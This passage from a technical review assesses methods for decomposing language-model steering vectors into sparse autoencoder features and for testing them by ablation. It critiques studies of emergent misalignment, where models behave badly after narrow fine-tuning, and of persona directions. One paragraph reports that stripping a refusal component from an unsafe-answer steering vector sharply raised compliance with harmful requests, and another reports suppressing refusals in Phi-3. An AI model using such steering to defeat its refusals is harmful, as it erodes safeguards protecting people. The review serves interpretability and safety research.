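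Their conclusion that the decomposition reflects only the offset is slightly too strong. Feature 12695 scored 22.64 for the corrigibility vector but at most 10.74 for the zero vector, so the steering vector did affect the decomposition. But without the zero vector for comparison, nobody could have told which entries were meaningful. The zero vector is an easy control to run for any decomposition that uses the encoder.

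Scaling up the steering vector does not solve the problem. Activations contain default components that are present for any text, and the encoder's offset compensates for them. Suppose the default component contributes −90 to a feature and the offset contributes +90. On ordinary text they cancel and the feature stays off. The subtraction that produces a steering vector removes the default component, so scaling the vector cannot restore the −90, and the +90 is left uncancelled.

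### The wrong feature with a good score

Mayne and colleagues also found that direct encoding cannot represent a steering vector turning features down, because the SAE permits only positive coefficients. This affects features that are more active on the negative prompts than on the positive ones. For corrigibility, these made up 51.2% of the features active on either set of prompts. For each of the seven behaviours, they made up between 44 and 58 of the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two sets.

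It can also put another feature in their place. Feature 14004 was active on the negative corrigibility prompts and inactive on the positive ones. Feature 3517 was rarely active on either, but the cosine between the two features' directions is −0.82. Consider a simplified vector that does nothing except turn feature 14004 down by one unit:

v = −d₁₄₀₀₄

Its projections on the two directions are

v·d₁₄₀₀₄ = −1

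v·d₃₅₁₇ = −(−0.82) = +0.82

If the encoder takes these projections and sets negative values to zero, it returns 0 for feature 14004 and 0.82 for feature 3517. The decomposition therefore attributes the vector to feature 3517, which was barely active on the prompts.

The geometric error would not show that the feature's label was wrong. The rebuilt vector, 0.82 d₃₅₁₇, has a cosine of 0.82 with v, so its error is 1 − 0.82², or 0.33. This single feature captures two-thirds of v's squared length and would probably steer quite well.

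In an appendix, Mayne and colleagues suggest that the right description of the steering vector v may depend on the text. Adding v reduces the activation of feature 14004 when that feature is active, but an inactive feature can't be reduced further, and adding v may then activate feature 3517 instead. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) shows more generally that adding α along one feature's direction shifts another feature's reconstruction by about αc, where c is the cosine between the two directions.

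### Leaving out the encoder

Researchers can keep the SAE's decoder directions and find the coefficients in another way. Google DeepMind used gradient pursuit, which builds up the sum one feature at a time:

1. Start with no features, so that the remainder r is v itself.
2. Choose the feature whose decoder direction has the largest dot product with r.
3. Adjust the coefficients of all the chosen features to make r shorter.
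4. Repeat with the new remainder until the sum contains k features.

This solves the offset problem, and a zero vector correctly returns no features. It does not solve the sign problem if the coefficients must be positive. In the corrigibility example, it would still select feature 3517. Allowing negative coefficients would let it select feature 14004, but it could also subtract features that were inactive on all of the prompts.

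On ordinary activations, gradient pursuit preserved more of the model's performance than the encoder did with the same number of features. A random dictionary of the same size performed very poorly. Gradient pursuit and the encoder did not always find the same features. For one feature that Google DeepMind checked, their values agreed closely when the feature was strongly active, but their weaker values were barely correlated.

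Results for steering vectors are mixed. One group used gradient pursuit to rebuild a refusal direction from just two features in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Based on the texts that activated them most, both features appeared related to refusal, and one seemed to respond more to apologies. Removing the rebuilt direction from the model suppressed refusals better than removing the original, and nearly as well as removing a direction optimised for refusal. It did not lower scores on a general knowledge test. Encoding harmful and harmless prompts separately and subtracting the results led to the same two features.

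The group doubted that these results were robust. The results got worse with more or fewer features, and the test used 100 prompts and one automatic safety judge. The original direction may also have been a weak baseline, because the group had inferred it from the weights of a modified model that no longer refuses.

The same group had less success with sycophancy. It rebuilt a steering vector from three features, which were active on answers (some of them wrong), repeated phrases and multiple-choice text. When asked about eating sweets at every meal, the model steered with the rebuilt vector said it agreed and then argued against the idea. The group found no small set of features that reproduced the effect in two generations of Gemma. The vector came from multiple-choice questions, so the features may have captured the multiple-choice format more than sycophancy.

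### Choosing coefficients by their effect

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, had similar trouble rebuilding task vectors from SAE features. They make a task vector by showing the model examples such as "hot → cold" and averaging its activations at the arrows. Adding this vector to a prompt with no examples can make the model perform the task. In Gemma 1 2B, encoding task vectors directly with an SAE activated more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant, and the reconstructed vectors had a noticeably weaker effect. Gradient pursuit with 5 or 20 features did not preserve the effect either.

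A task vector is an average, not a difference, so it still contains the default components. But averaging can itself hide features. If a feature has an activation of 10 on one prompt in ten and is otherwise off, its average is 1. In the SAE that Mayne and colleagues used, a feature must reach 1.12 to count as active, so this one could disappear from the decomposition of the average. An earlier post from the same project, *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning*, therefore notes that there is no canonical way to turn an arbitrary vector into SAE features.

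Kharlapenko and colleagues' solution was to fit the coefficients θ to the behaviour. They start with the SAE's own decomposition, steer the model with the resulting vector, and adjust θ to reduce

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ‖θ‖₁

The first term measures how badly the model does the task, and the second penalises large coefficients, which drives many of them to zero. Across several Gemma models and SAEs, this removed 50% to 80% of the active features while keeping the vector's effect.

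A rebuilt vector that keeps the original's effect is weak evidence here, because the method optimises for keeping it. The remaining features' behaviour on other text and tasks is more informative. For example, the antonym feature is active on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the second word of the pair. Most features with a strong effect on one task hardly affected unrelated tasks, which is evidence of discriminant validity. Translation tasks were an exception because several shared a feature.

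*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) calculates the coefficients without such a search. It approximates the distance between the model's output distribution and that of a target data set by

J(z) ≈ tᵀz + ½ zᵀQz

leaving out a constant. Here t describes how the distance starts to change as each feature is added, and Q describes how the effects curve and interact. For a chosen set of features S, the best coefficients are

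z_S = −Q_SS⁻¹ t_S

The feature coefficients can be negative, so features can be turned down. The formula does not include the original steering vector, so a good result would show that SAE features can steer the model without showing what an existing vector contains.

### Encoding the prompts before subtracting

Mayne and colleagues proposed encoding the activations for each prompt first and subtracting afterwards:

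z = mean f(a⁺) − mean f(a⁻)

This addresses both problems, because the SAE receives only real activations and z_i is negative when feature i is more active on the negative prompts. In the corrigibility example, feature 14004 would get its negative coefficient and feature 3517 would get almost none. However, the SAE's errors on both sets of prompts carry over into the result, including the structured part that averaging does not remove.

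They left the test to future work, but Google DeepMind had already tried a similar one. Its wedding vector was the difference between the activations for "I talk about weddings constantly" and for the same sentence with "do not talk". The team measured how often the steered text contained wedding-related words and how much the vector raised the model's loss on ordinary text. The vector rebuilt from both encodings was worse than the original at medium steering strengths but slightly better at small and large ones.

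Selecting the features with obvious labels, such as "weddings" and "talk", produced a much worse vector. A vector built from the ten strongest features of the positive prompt steered drastically better after adding three to five features that were active only on the negative prompt. Google DeepMind could not explain why those added features mattered so much. Any decomposition that allowed only positive coefficients would have left them out.

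### Keeping the features that distinguish the prompts

A steering vector may also contain many small differences that have nothing to do with the concept. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, tried to remove them. They encode all the prompts, keep the k features whose average activity differs most between the two sets, and set the rest to zero. They then decode, add the SAE's original error back to each activation, and compute the mean difference as usual. The result is

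v′ = v − Σ_{i not kept} (mean f_i(a⁺) − mean f_i(a⁻)) d_i

v′ is the original vector minus some features, so it still contains whatever the SAE failed to capture. This protects the steering effect from SAE error but leaves part of the vector unexplained.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on six behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, with 50 prompts each. They measured how many percentage points steering added to the share of the model's answers that matched the desired behaviour. The figures below are their results, averaged over the six behaviours.

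| Features kept | Mean difference | Probe direction |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector | 19.7 | 17.3 |
| 1,000 | 23.3 | 13.7 |
| 2,000 | 21.7 | 14.0 |
| 5,000 | 19.0 | 16.3 |
| 10,000 | 23.0 | 12.3 |
| Best k for each behaviour | 25.7 | 18.3 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise the best k for each behaviour, which makes the method look better than it would with k fixed in advance. With the same k for every behaviour, the mean-difference vector gained at most 3.7 points and lost slightly at k = 5,000, while the probe got worse at every k. With 50 prompts per behaviour, two answers are worth 4 points, so these differences are small. When the team amplified the discarded features, steering generally became less successful. This supports the idea that those features contain noise, although amplifying almost anything irrelevant might do harm.

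Even where the method improves steering, a list of 1,000 features doesn't explain much, because someone would still have to work out which of them matter.

### Describing a vector by its effects

Another approach is to leave the vector intact and ask what it does to the model's text. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, generate text with and without steering, run both sets of text through the unsteered model, and encode the activations. The effect of the vector is then

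y = mean f(steered text) − mean f(unsteered text)

The SAE again receives ordinary activations, and effects can be positive or negative, so neither of Mayne and colleagues' problems arises. But y describes the text that the vector leads to, which may differ from what the vector contains. For example, one feature in Gemma-2-2B is active on a month that follows a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with its decoder direction made the model write the digits of years. A year naturally follows a day and month, but anyone labelling the vector from its output would have called it a year vector.

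Chalnev and colleagues measured these effects for 50,000 vectors and fitted a linear map, ŷ = xM + b, that predicts the effects of any vector x. They could use the map in reverse to construct a vector that activates a chosen feature with few side effects. Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, combined this method with several of the other repairs. They encoded both sets of prompts, subtracted one result from the other, and discarded features that were active on more than 1% of tokens or mainly marked the start of a text. They kept the strongest positive and negative features and used Chalnev and colleagues' map to construct a vector that should produce them.

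Both teams tested nine steering goals, such as anger, weddings and London. A language model scored how well the text met the goal and how coherent it was, each from 0 to 1, and the teams multiplied the two scores. The table shows averages over the nine goals.

| Test | Mean difference | One relevant SAE feature | Vector targeting that feature | Vector targeting several features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
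| Chalnev and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | not tested |
| Soo and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Soo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

In all three tests, adding a relevant feature's decoder direction steered worse on average than adding the mean difference. A vector chosen to produce a feature in the model's text did so better than the feature's own direction. A feature with a matching label is therefore not necessarily a good substitute for a steering vector.

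The advantage of targeted vectors varies by goal. In Chalnev and colleagues' test, much of it comes from London, where the mean difference scored 0.05 and the targeted vector 0.54. Without London, the averages are 0.24 and 0.34. In the larger model, the vector targeting several features beat the mean difference on only five of the nine goals. Soo and colleagues also tuned the number of positive and negative features, which gave their method an extra chance to fit the test.

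### Training a small SAE on differences

All these repairs use an SAE dictionary learned from ordinary activations. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* instead trains a new SAE on differences between activations, so that steering vectors are no longer off-distribution. For each token's activation in the positive texts, it finds the most similar activation in a batch of negative texts and subtracts one from the other. The SAE then learns to rebuild these differences from only 16 features, with about four active at a time. It has no decoder offset, so every reconstruction is a sum of decoder directions. The coefficients are still positive, but the SAE can learn a separate direction for turning something down.

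The study tested two data sets, one medical and one of safe and unsafe answers, at two layers in each of two models. Language models interpreted the 16 directions by their steering effects and kept between two and seven that seemed distinct and relevant. To check whether each direction had a consistent effect, the study had a language model name the main concept that the direction introduced in each of 128 responses. In seven of the eight settings, these names were more similar on average for the retained directions than for the mean difference.

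The evidence that an SAE is needed is weaker. Putting randomly chosen differences through the same filter produced part of the improvement. Directions from singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main axes of variation, were more consistent than the SAE's in five of the eight settings. But the two methods found different concepts. For one Llama layer, the SAE produced directions for disruption, grooming, hacking and explosives, while the only direction that survived from singular value decomposition was for the word "online".

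In the decomposition, the mean-difference vector for unsafe answers appeared to include a component that makes the model refuse. A further experiment tested whether removing this component would make the vector more effective. On a benchmark that scores compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.018 without steering, 0.057 with the original vector at layer 13, and 0.352 with the refusal component removed from the vector. The gains were much smaller in the other three settings, and in one of them the score stayed below that of the unsteered model.

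This is better evidence for the refusal component than a low reconstruction error would be, because the experiment could easily have failed. It does not show that the 16 features are the right parts of the vector. The study reports that the decomposition depends on the SAE's starting weights, the training sample and the number of features, although the concepts were broadly similar across random seeds. It also measured how consistent the parts were, not how much of the mean difference they rebuild together.

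### What a good or poor reconstruction allows one to conclude

If a few features rebuild a sentiment vector with low error, and the rebuilt vector has the same effect on new prompts at the same strength, then those features are sufficient to account for most of what the original vector does. Their labels may still be wrong, as the example with the −0.82 cosine shows. Researchers should check that features with positive coefficients are more active on the positive prompts, and that those with negative coefficients are more active on the negative ones. Ablation is needed to test whether the model needs the features.

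If the reconstruction error is low but the effect disappears when steering with v̂, the part that steers is probably in the remainder, r = v − v̂. Steering with r at its own length is an easy test of this. If r makes reviews more positive and v̂ does not, the chosen features leave out the part of the vector that produces the effect. If neither works alone, the effect may need both parts together or a steering vector of a certain length.

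Direct encoding fails even when the SAE has the right features, so a poor result from it supports hardly any conclusion. The result is more informative if encoding the prompts separately and gradient pursuit also fail, while the same SAE can rebuild vectors for other concepts. In that case, the SAE may lack the concept or spread it over too many features. The problem could also be in the steering vector, for example if it mostly represents the format of the prompts.

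Sometimes the rebuilt vector steers better than the original. In Google DeepMind's anger experiment, one feature provided only 16% of the total SAE activity on the relevant token, yet steering with it gave a better trade-off between angry text and damage to the model than steering with the whole vector. Removing two features for blank spaces from the wedding vector also improved it. The team had added the spaces only to make the two prompts equally long.

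A rebuilt vector can steer more strongly than the original even if the SAE has found nothing new. Suppose a vector of length one has a component of 0.6 that steers and a perpendicular component of 0.8 that does nothing. Removing the second component and rescaling the vector to length one multiplies the effect by 1/0.6, or about 1.67, but the new vector's cosine with the original is only 0.6. The features would then explain why the original vector steers, but not most of what it contains.

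A better score can also come from choosing the best of several versions, or from stronger steering that works in a different way. Google DeepMind got its best results for anger at more than 30 times the feature's normal activity. To tell these explanations apart, researchers can compare the vectors at strengths that cause equal side effects, using prompts that played no part in choosing the features. As a control, they can remove an equally large set of random features. If removing the supposedly irrelevant features helps and removing random ones doesn't, that is evidence that the SAE separated the concept from the noise.

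## Does ablating the aligned features remove the behaviour?

The third test is to ablate the aligned features and check whether the behaviour weakens, since a good reconstruction doesn't show whether the behaviour depends on them. "The behaviour" can mean either what steering produces or what the model does without steering, and the two require different experiments.

### Three versions of the test

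Researchers can delete the aligned features from the steering vector before applying it. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* removed a refusal component this way and found that the remaining vector steered better. Such tests show which part of the vector produces the steering effect, but not whether the unsteered model uses those features.

To test whether the aligned features are necessary for what the model does on its own, researchers have to ablate them while the model produces the behaviour without steering, for example while it classifies a positive review.

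Another option is to steer at one layer and ablate features at a later one. If steering at layer 10 makes reviews positive and ablating a few features at layer 15 blocks this, the effect depends on those features. Layer 15 has its own SAE, and the layers in between have changed what the steering vector contributes. The aligned features there are the ones closest to the change that steering causes at layer 15:

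u = mean(h₁₅ | steered) − mean(h₁₅ | unsteered)

Steering and ablating at the same layer is simpler, but partly circular. Suppose v has length one, and the researcher adds αv and then projects out a direction d whose cosine with v is c. The activation becomes

[h − (h·d)d] + α(v − cd)

The part in square brackets is the unsteered activation with d projected out, and the rest is the steering vector with d projected out. If c is 1, the second part is zero and steering has no effect, whatever d represents and even if v is random. If c is 0.8, the remaining steering vector is 0.6 times its original length. The behaviour may therefore weaken just because the researcher has subtracted most of what they added.

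### Running the test

The ablation should remove the chosen features and nothing else. Replacing the activation with the SAE's output minus those features would also discard everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, which can damage the model by itself. Researchers avoid this by adding the SAE's error back:

h ← (ĥ − Σ f_i d_i) + (h − ĥ) = h − Σ f_i d_i

Here ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of h, and the sums run over the ablated features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of an image encoder, uses this method to subtract exactly one feature's contribution from every token, then runs the later layers on what remains. The subtraction changes nothing where the feature is inactive, whereas projecting out d alters every activation that has a component along d.

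Ablating almost any active feature does some damage, so the test needs random control sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly their features are active. Even these controls may not be enough. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined the features that jointly reconstruct the axis along which a model's activations vary most. Each of the ten models had 38 to 106 of these features, about 1% of those in use. They accounted for 2 to 66 times their proportionate share of the total ablation effect, and hardly any recurred in another training run. Such a feature could seem necessary for many unrelated behaviours, so researchers should also match the controls on cosine similarity with this axis.

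Researchers should ablate the features one at a time and then together. One SAE may split a concept that another represents with a single feature, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* allows a feature's counterpart in a second SAE to consist of up to eight features. When features can substitute for one another, as in the steering-grid study, only joint ablation shows that the model needs them. Researchers also need the usual control on an unrelated task.

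### A worked example

Suppose a model gives a film a positive verdict in 10% of its responses without steering and in 70% with it. With the aligned features ablated at a later layer, the steered rate is 25%. With matched control features ablated instead, it is 65%. The shares of the steering effect removed are

aligned features: (70 − 25) / (70 − 10) = 45/60 = 75%

matched controls: (70 − 65) / (70 − 10) = 5/60 ≈ 8%

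If each rate comes from 200 independent responses, the 95% interval for the 75% figure runs from about 63% to 87%. The 5-point drop with the control features has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the controls may have had no effect.

The calculation assumes that ablation leaves the unsteered rate at 10%, which researchers should check. If ablating the aligned features lowers that rate to 2%, steering still adds 23 points in the ablated model, compared with 60 in the intact one. Ablation then removes 37 of those 60 points, or 62% of the steering effect. The other 8 points of the drop in the steered rate come from a change in the model's unsteered behaviour.

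Ablating each feature alone also can't show how much it contributes to the 75%. If two features are interchangeable, ablating either one might remove only 5% of the effect, while ablating both removes 75%.

### Two routes to emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad data, is a good case for comparing methods because several teams have studied it in different ways. In this literature, an "aligned" model is one that behaves well. The word has a different meaning in "aligned features", so this section uses "well-behaved" for models.

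In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on middle-layer activations from the base version of GPT-4o. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice in fields such as health and law, and ranked the features by how much fine-tuning increased their activation on 44 test prompts. They steered the original model with each of 1,000 candidates and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of responses incoherent.

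The strongest feature, called "toxic persona", is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters and on prompts to play one. Steering GPT-4o with it caused misalignment, and steering the fine-tuned models against it suppressed misalignment. The change in its activity also separated all the misaligned models from the well-behaved ones.

Negative steering subtracts a multiple of d at every token, including tokens where the feature is off, whereas SAE ablation removes only the feature's existing activity. Steering can therefore push the activations further from the persona than they ever were in the original model. The steering result shows that the direction can control misalignment, but it is weaker evidence that the fine-tuned models depend on it.

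The behaviour also seems to involve more than one feature. When Wang and colleagues measured several kinds of misbehaviour separately, no single feature produced the same mix as any of the fine-tuned models. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors.

Soligo and colleagues (2025) used a mean difference instead. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and subtracted its average activation on well-behaved responses from its average on misaligned ones. According to Wang and colleagues, steering the well-behaved model with this vector made it misaligned. Nadaf (2026) summarises the ablation results in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Projecting out the layer 24 direction at every layer reduced misaligned responses from 17% to 0.25%, and projecting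 it out only at layer 24 reduced them to 4%. Projecting out the same direction also removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment in models fine-tuned on other data with other procedures.

The transfer to other models is especially useful evidence because their data wasn't used to compute the direction. If the direction had reflected only a quirk of one data set, such as the style of its bad medical advice, removing it should have had little effect on the other models. But all the models started from the same checkpoint, so the transfer doesn't show that the direction matters in other model families.

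Both teams found that a low-dimensional change inside the model could switch misalignment on and off. One used an SAE trained without labels and the other used labelled responses, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that narrow training strengthens something general. It isn't evidence that they found the same direction, because GPT-4o and Qwen have different activation spaces and a cosine between the two vectors would not be meaningful. The success of a single mean-difference vector is also compatible with the ten SAE features, since an average can combine several features. Soligo and colleagues cautioned that a more complex representation might underlie their single direction.

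### What did later studies find?

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the SAE analysis in four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They compared each misaligned model with a copy fine-tuned on good advice in the same field. This cancels much of the general effect of fine-tuning, which confounded the Llama study described earlier because that study compared its misaligned model with the original.

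The candidates were about 30 features per model, chosen by reading the labels of the features that had changed most. Only 20% of them induced misalignment when added to a well-behaved model. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, produced a misalignment rate of 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning.

As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 random features from the same pool of strongly changed features in each of three models. The figures are average misalignment rates at the best strength for each feature.

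| Model | Selected features (%) | Random features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.22 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.28 | 0.20 |

The labels therefore helped to find features that affect misalignment, although most of the selected features had little effect. The size of the change in a feature's activity did not predict how well the feature steered the model.

Vetter and colleagues then steered the misaligned models against the features that had induced misalignment. Steering against one Gemma 2 feature reduced misalignment to about 1% in models trained on medical, legal and security data. But steering against the features that induced misalignment most strongly in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not do this consistently across the three fields. So a feature can be enough to cause misalignment in a well-behaved model even if a misaligned model does not rely on it. An earlier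 study that selected features differently had also found three of the four effective Llama features. Both studies used the same SAE, so the overlap is mainly evidence that the selection is reliable.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested mean differences in Qwen2.5 models. Projecting out a model's own misalignment direction reduced misaligned responses from about 21% to 10%, a much smaller effect than in Soligo and colleagues' model. They also took a direction from one model and added it to another that shared only pretraining with the first. This produced misalignment in 2.83% of responses, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

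Drake and Eberstadt's comparison of directions from four training sets also shows that raw cosines can be misleading. The directions for financial and sports advice had a cosine of 0.57, which fell to 0.04 after they rescaled the activations to reduce the influence of axes that vary a lot. The highest rescaled cosine between two training sets was 0.27, for code and medical advice, whereas repeated training on code gave cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. Soligo and colleagues reported raw cosines above 0.8 between training sets at most layers, but part of that agreement may also come from axes that vary a lot, so their ablations across models are better evidence of a shared mechanism.

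To find the direction without using a misaligned model, Nadaf ran the unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical responses preceded by two different instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in activations gave a small subspace, a set of several directions treated as a unit.

Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered the later misalignment rate from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension left it at 27.5%. But when Nadaf removed the persona subspace only after fine-tuning, 36% of the misalignment disappeared (95% interval 17% to 52%). The subspace therefore seems to matter much more for learning the behaviour than for producing it afterwards. Removing the direction in Soligo and colleagues' study may have reduced misalignment more because the direction came from a misaligned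 model and they removed it at every layer, whereas Nadaf removed the subspace at three layers.

Changing activations during training does not always have the intended effect. Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice, and the misalignment rate rose from about 24% to about 50%. Random controls did not raise it. Adding a fixed negative push along a direction can therefore have the opposite effect from projecting that direction out, which is another reason to distinguish the two operations.

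In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the components that produce the misalignment direction. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on bad medical, financial and sports advice and computed a mean difference for each. They then copied the output of one attention head (one of several parallel parts of an attention module) at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original, and measured how far this turned the original's activation towards the misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three models.

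The test replaced the five heads' outputs in each misaligned model with those of the original model. The last column shows the average result for ten random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the original five.

| Training data | Intact model (%) | Five selected heads replaced (%) | Random heads replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
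| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

A direction found by averaging activations helped identify parts of the network that matter for the behaviour. The selected heads account for about three-quarters of the misalignment in the financial and sports models, but only 41% in the medical model, where the random heads also had some effect. The test used nine prompts with 16 responses each, so the exact shares are uncertain.

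### Can different steering vectors use the same circuit?

Ablation can also show whether two vectors work in the same way despite pointing in different directions. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied this in *What Drives Representation Steering?* for refusal, where a model declines a request. They compared a mean-difference vector with two trained vectors. One was trained to make responses with the desired behaviour more likely, and the other to favour those responses over paired alternatives. They added all three at the same layer in each model.

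They treated the model as a network of connections between components and estimated how much each connection contributed to the steering effect. To test a circuit (a small set of these connections), they steered the model and ablated all other connections in later layers by holding them at their unsteered values.

For the mean-difference vector, circuits with 8% to 11% of the connections preserved about 85% of the effect on next-token scores in the three models tested. The connections outside the circuit preserved almost none of it. Cheng and colleagues had all three vectors for two of the models. When they compared the vectors' circuits in those models, about 90% or more of the smaller circuit's connections were also in the larger one. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 14%, because the largest circuits contained about 14% of all connections.

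Overlapping circuits can still function differently, so the circuits were also swapped between vectors. A circuit found with one vector preserved most of the effect of the others, whereas random circuits twice the size preserved less than 10%. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, so a low cosine similarity is weak evidence that two steering vectors work through different mechanisms.

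Soligo and colleagues saw a similar pattern in emergent misalignment. Nadaf reports that a small set of added weights produced an update whose cosine similarity with the mean-difference vector was only 0.04. But by layer 40, the changes the two vectors caused had reached a cosine similarity of 0.42.

The swap does not rule out that many vectors added at that layer would act through the same connections, whatever concept they represent. Random circuits cannot test this, because the test needs a vector for a different concept, such as formality. If a formality vector also kept most of its effect in the refusal circuit, the circuit would be a common route from that layer to the output. Otherwise, the agreement between the three refusal vectors would be much better evidence about refusal.

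### Can a concept disappear while the output stays the same?

Ablation can also do the reverse, removing a model's detectable representation of a concept without changing its output. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, tested this with transcoders, which resemble SAEs except that their features reproduce the output of an MLP instead of an activation vector. The researchers traced one graph of the features that contributed to a probe's score and another of those that contributed to the model's choice of next token. They then ablated features that appeared in only one graph, or in both.

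The table shows the results for two concepts in Gemma-2-2B. A token counts as changed if ablation alters the model's most likely next token.

| Features ablated | Toxicity score | Tokens changed (%) | Truthfulness score | Tokens changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.52 | 0 | 41.87 | 0 |
| In the probe graph only | 41.28 | 0 | 29.84 | 25 |
| In the token graph only | 101.82 | 100 | 41.84 | 100 |
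| In both graphs | 36.50 | 38 | 2.93 | 67 |

Ablating the probe-only features lowered the toxicity score by 60% but changed no next tokens. Suppose the model is given a news report that quotes a toxic message and says that the platform then acted on it. The next word may be "removed", and the model can represent the quote's toxicity without needing that representation to choose the word.

This is weaker evidence for a clean separation between detecting a concept and generating text than Palit and colleagues suggest, because truthfulness was an exception and the selection of features made part of the result likely. The tracing method left the probe-only features out of its explanation of the next token, so we would expect removing them to have little effect on that token. Ablating the features in both graphs is a fairer test, and it often changed the output.

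The experiment also measured only the next token. A representation of toxicity might affect a later sentence, or whether the model refuses to continue the conversation. To test a behaviour that spans several sentences, researchers have to let the ablated model generate all of them.

### Why might a behaviour survive ablation?

If ablating the aligned features doesn't change the behaviour, the features may be irrelevant to it. The model may also have already had another copy of the information before the ablation, like the sentiment at the comma in Tigges and colleagues' study, which is called redundancy.

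Self-repair happens when later components change their output in response to the ablation and compensate for part of the lost effect. One component might be inactive while a feature is present and become active when the feature is removed. Another might normally suppress the behaviour, but suppress it less when the signal for the behaviour is weaker.

The normalisation step between layers can partly compensate for an ablation, even when no component has learned to act as a backup, because it rescales activations to a standard length. For example, if an activation of length 10 consists of a part of length 6 and a perpendicular remainder of length 8, ablating the first part leaves only the remainder, which normalisation scales up from 8 to 10. Any other evidence for the behaviour in that remainder becomes 25% stronger.

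Researchers can measure repair by recording the later components' outputs in an intact run and holding them at those values during the ablation. Suppose a model's score for a positive verdict is normally 8, and ablating the features lowers it to 3 when the later components are frozen but only to 6 when they run normally. The direct loss is 5 points, and changes in the later components restore 3 of them. If the two ablated scores were equal, self-repair could not explain why the behaviour survived, and redundancy would be more likely. The amount of repair is only an estimate, because freezing can produce unnatural combinations of activations.

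Joint ablation tests for redundancy more directly, if researchers can find the other copies. Ablating at all later layers can also stop the model from restoring the concept. This may explain why ablating at every layer worked better than ablating at one layer in Soligo and colleagues' study, but the results would also differ if the other layers had contributed independently from the start.

Sometimes an ablation fails because it has not removed its target. Nadaf edited the weights of a misaligned model to stop it from writing to the persona subspace. Steering brought the behaviour back at the same strength as before the edit, and about 97% of the newly measured persona direction lay inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to clear. Nadaf attributes this to editing weight directions that had almost nothing to do with the misalignment. Because this kind of failure can look like self-repair,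 researchers should measure the feature again after ablation before they look for a backup mechanism.

### When does ablation remove the behaviour for the wrong reason?

Ablation may also remove a behaviour by pushing the model's activations off-distribution and damaging its ability to write coherently. This is easy to miss in studies of misalignment, because a response usually counts as misaligned only if it is also coherent.

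Suppose a model writes 100 responses, of which 90 are coherent and 40 of those are misaligned. After ablation, only 45 of 100 responses are coherent, and 20 of those are misaligned. Misaligned responses have fallen from 40% to 20% of all responses, but they are still 44% of coherent ones. The ablation has made the model less coherent without making its coherent responses less likely to be misaligned, so researchers should report both shares.

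When Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of the selected heads, the number of coherent responses rose slightly in all three models, so a loss of coherence cannot explain the result. They used replacement outputs that the original model computed for the same text, which should be less disruptive than zeros. The equivalent for an SAE feature is to set it to its activity on a matched text without the concept, instead of switching it off.

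However, a model can give coherent answers and still be damaged in other ways. In Nadaf's training experiment, average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3 out of 100, but the model's score for the narrow bad behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The intervention may have removed a disposition to behave badly, or it may have left the model unable to portray a bad character. Asking it to write a convincing villain would help to distinguish these explanations, but Nadaf did not run that test on this model.

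The random subspace in that experiment had the same dimension and layers as the persona subspace, but did not account for the same share of the activations. Removing a subspace that the model uses heavily may do more harm than removing one it barely uses, whatever the two represent. A better control would remove a subspace that represents an unrelated concept and accounts for the same share of the activations.

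## What do tests with known answers show?

The worked example with Bayes' rule assumed that a test passes a wrong direction 30% of the time. Nobody can measure this rate in a real language model, because nobody has a list of the features the model uses. Agreement between methods can't establish the rate either, because the methods may share a mistake. Researchers can instead build a small model with known features, run the tests on it, and count how often they pass a wrong direction. They can also run the tests where there is nothing learned to find, such as on a random dictionary, and check that nothing passes.

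### Bal's audit

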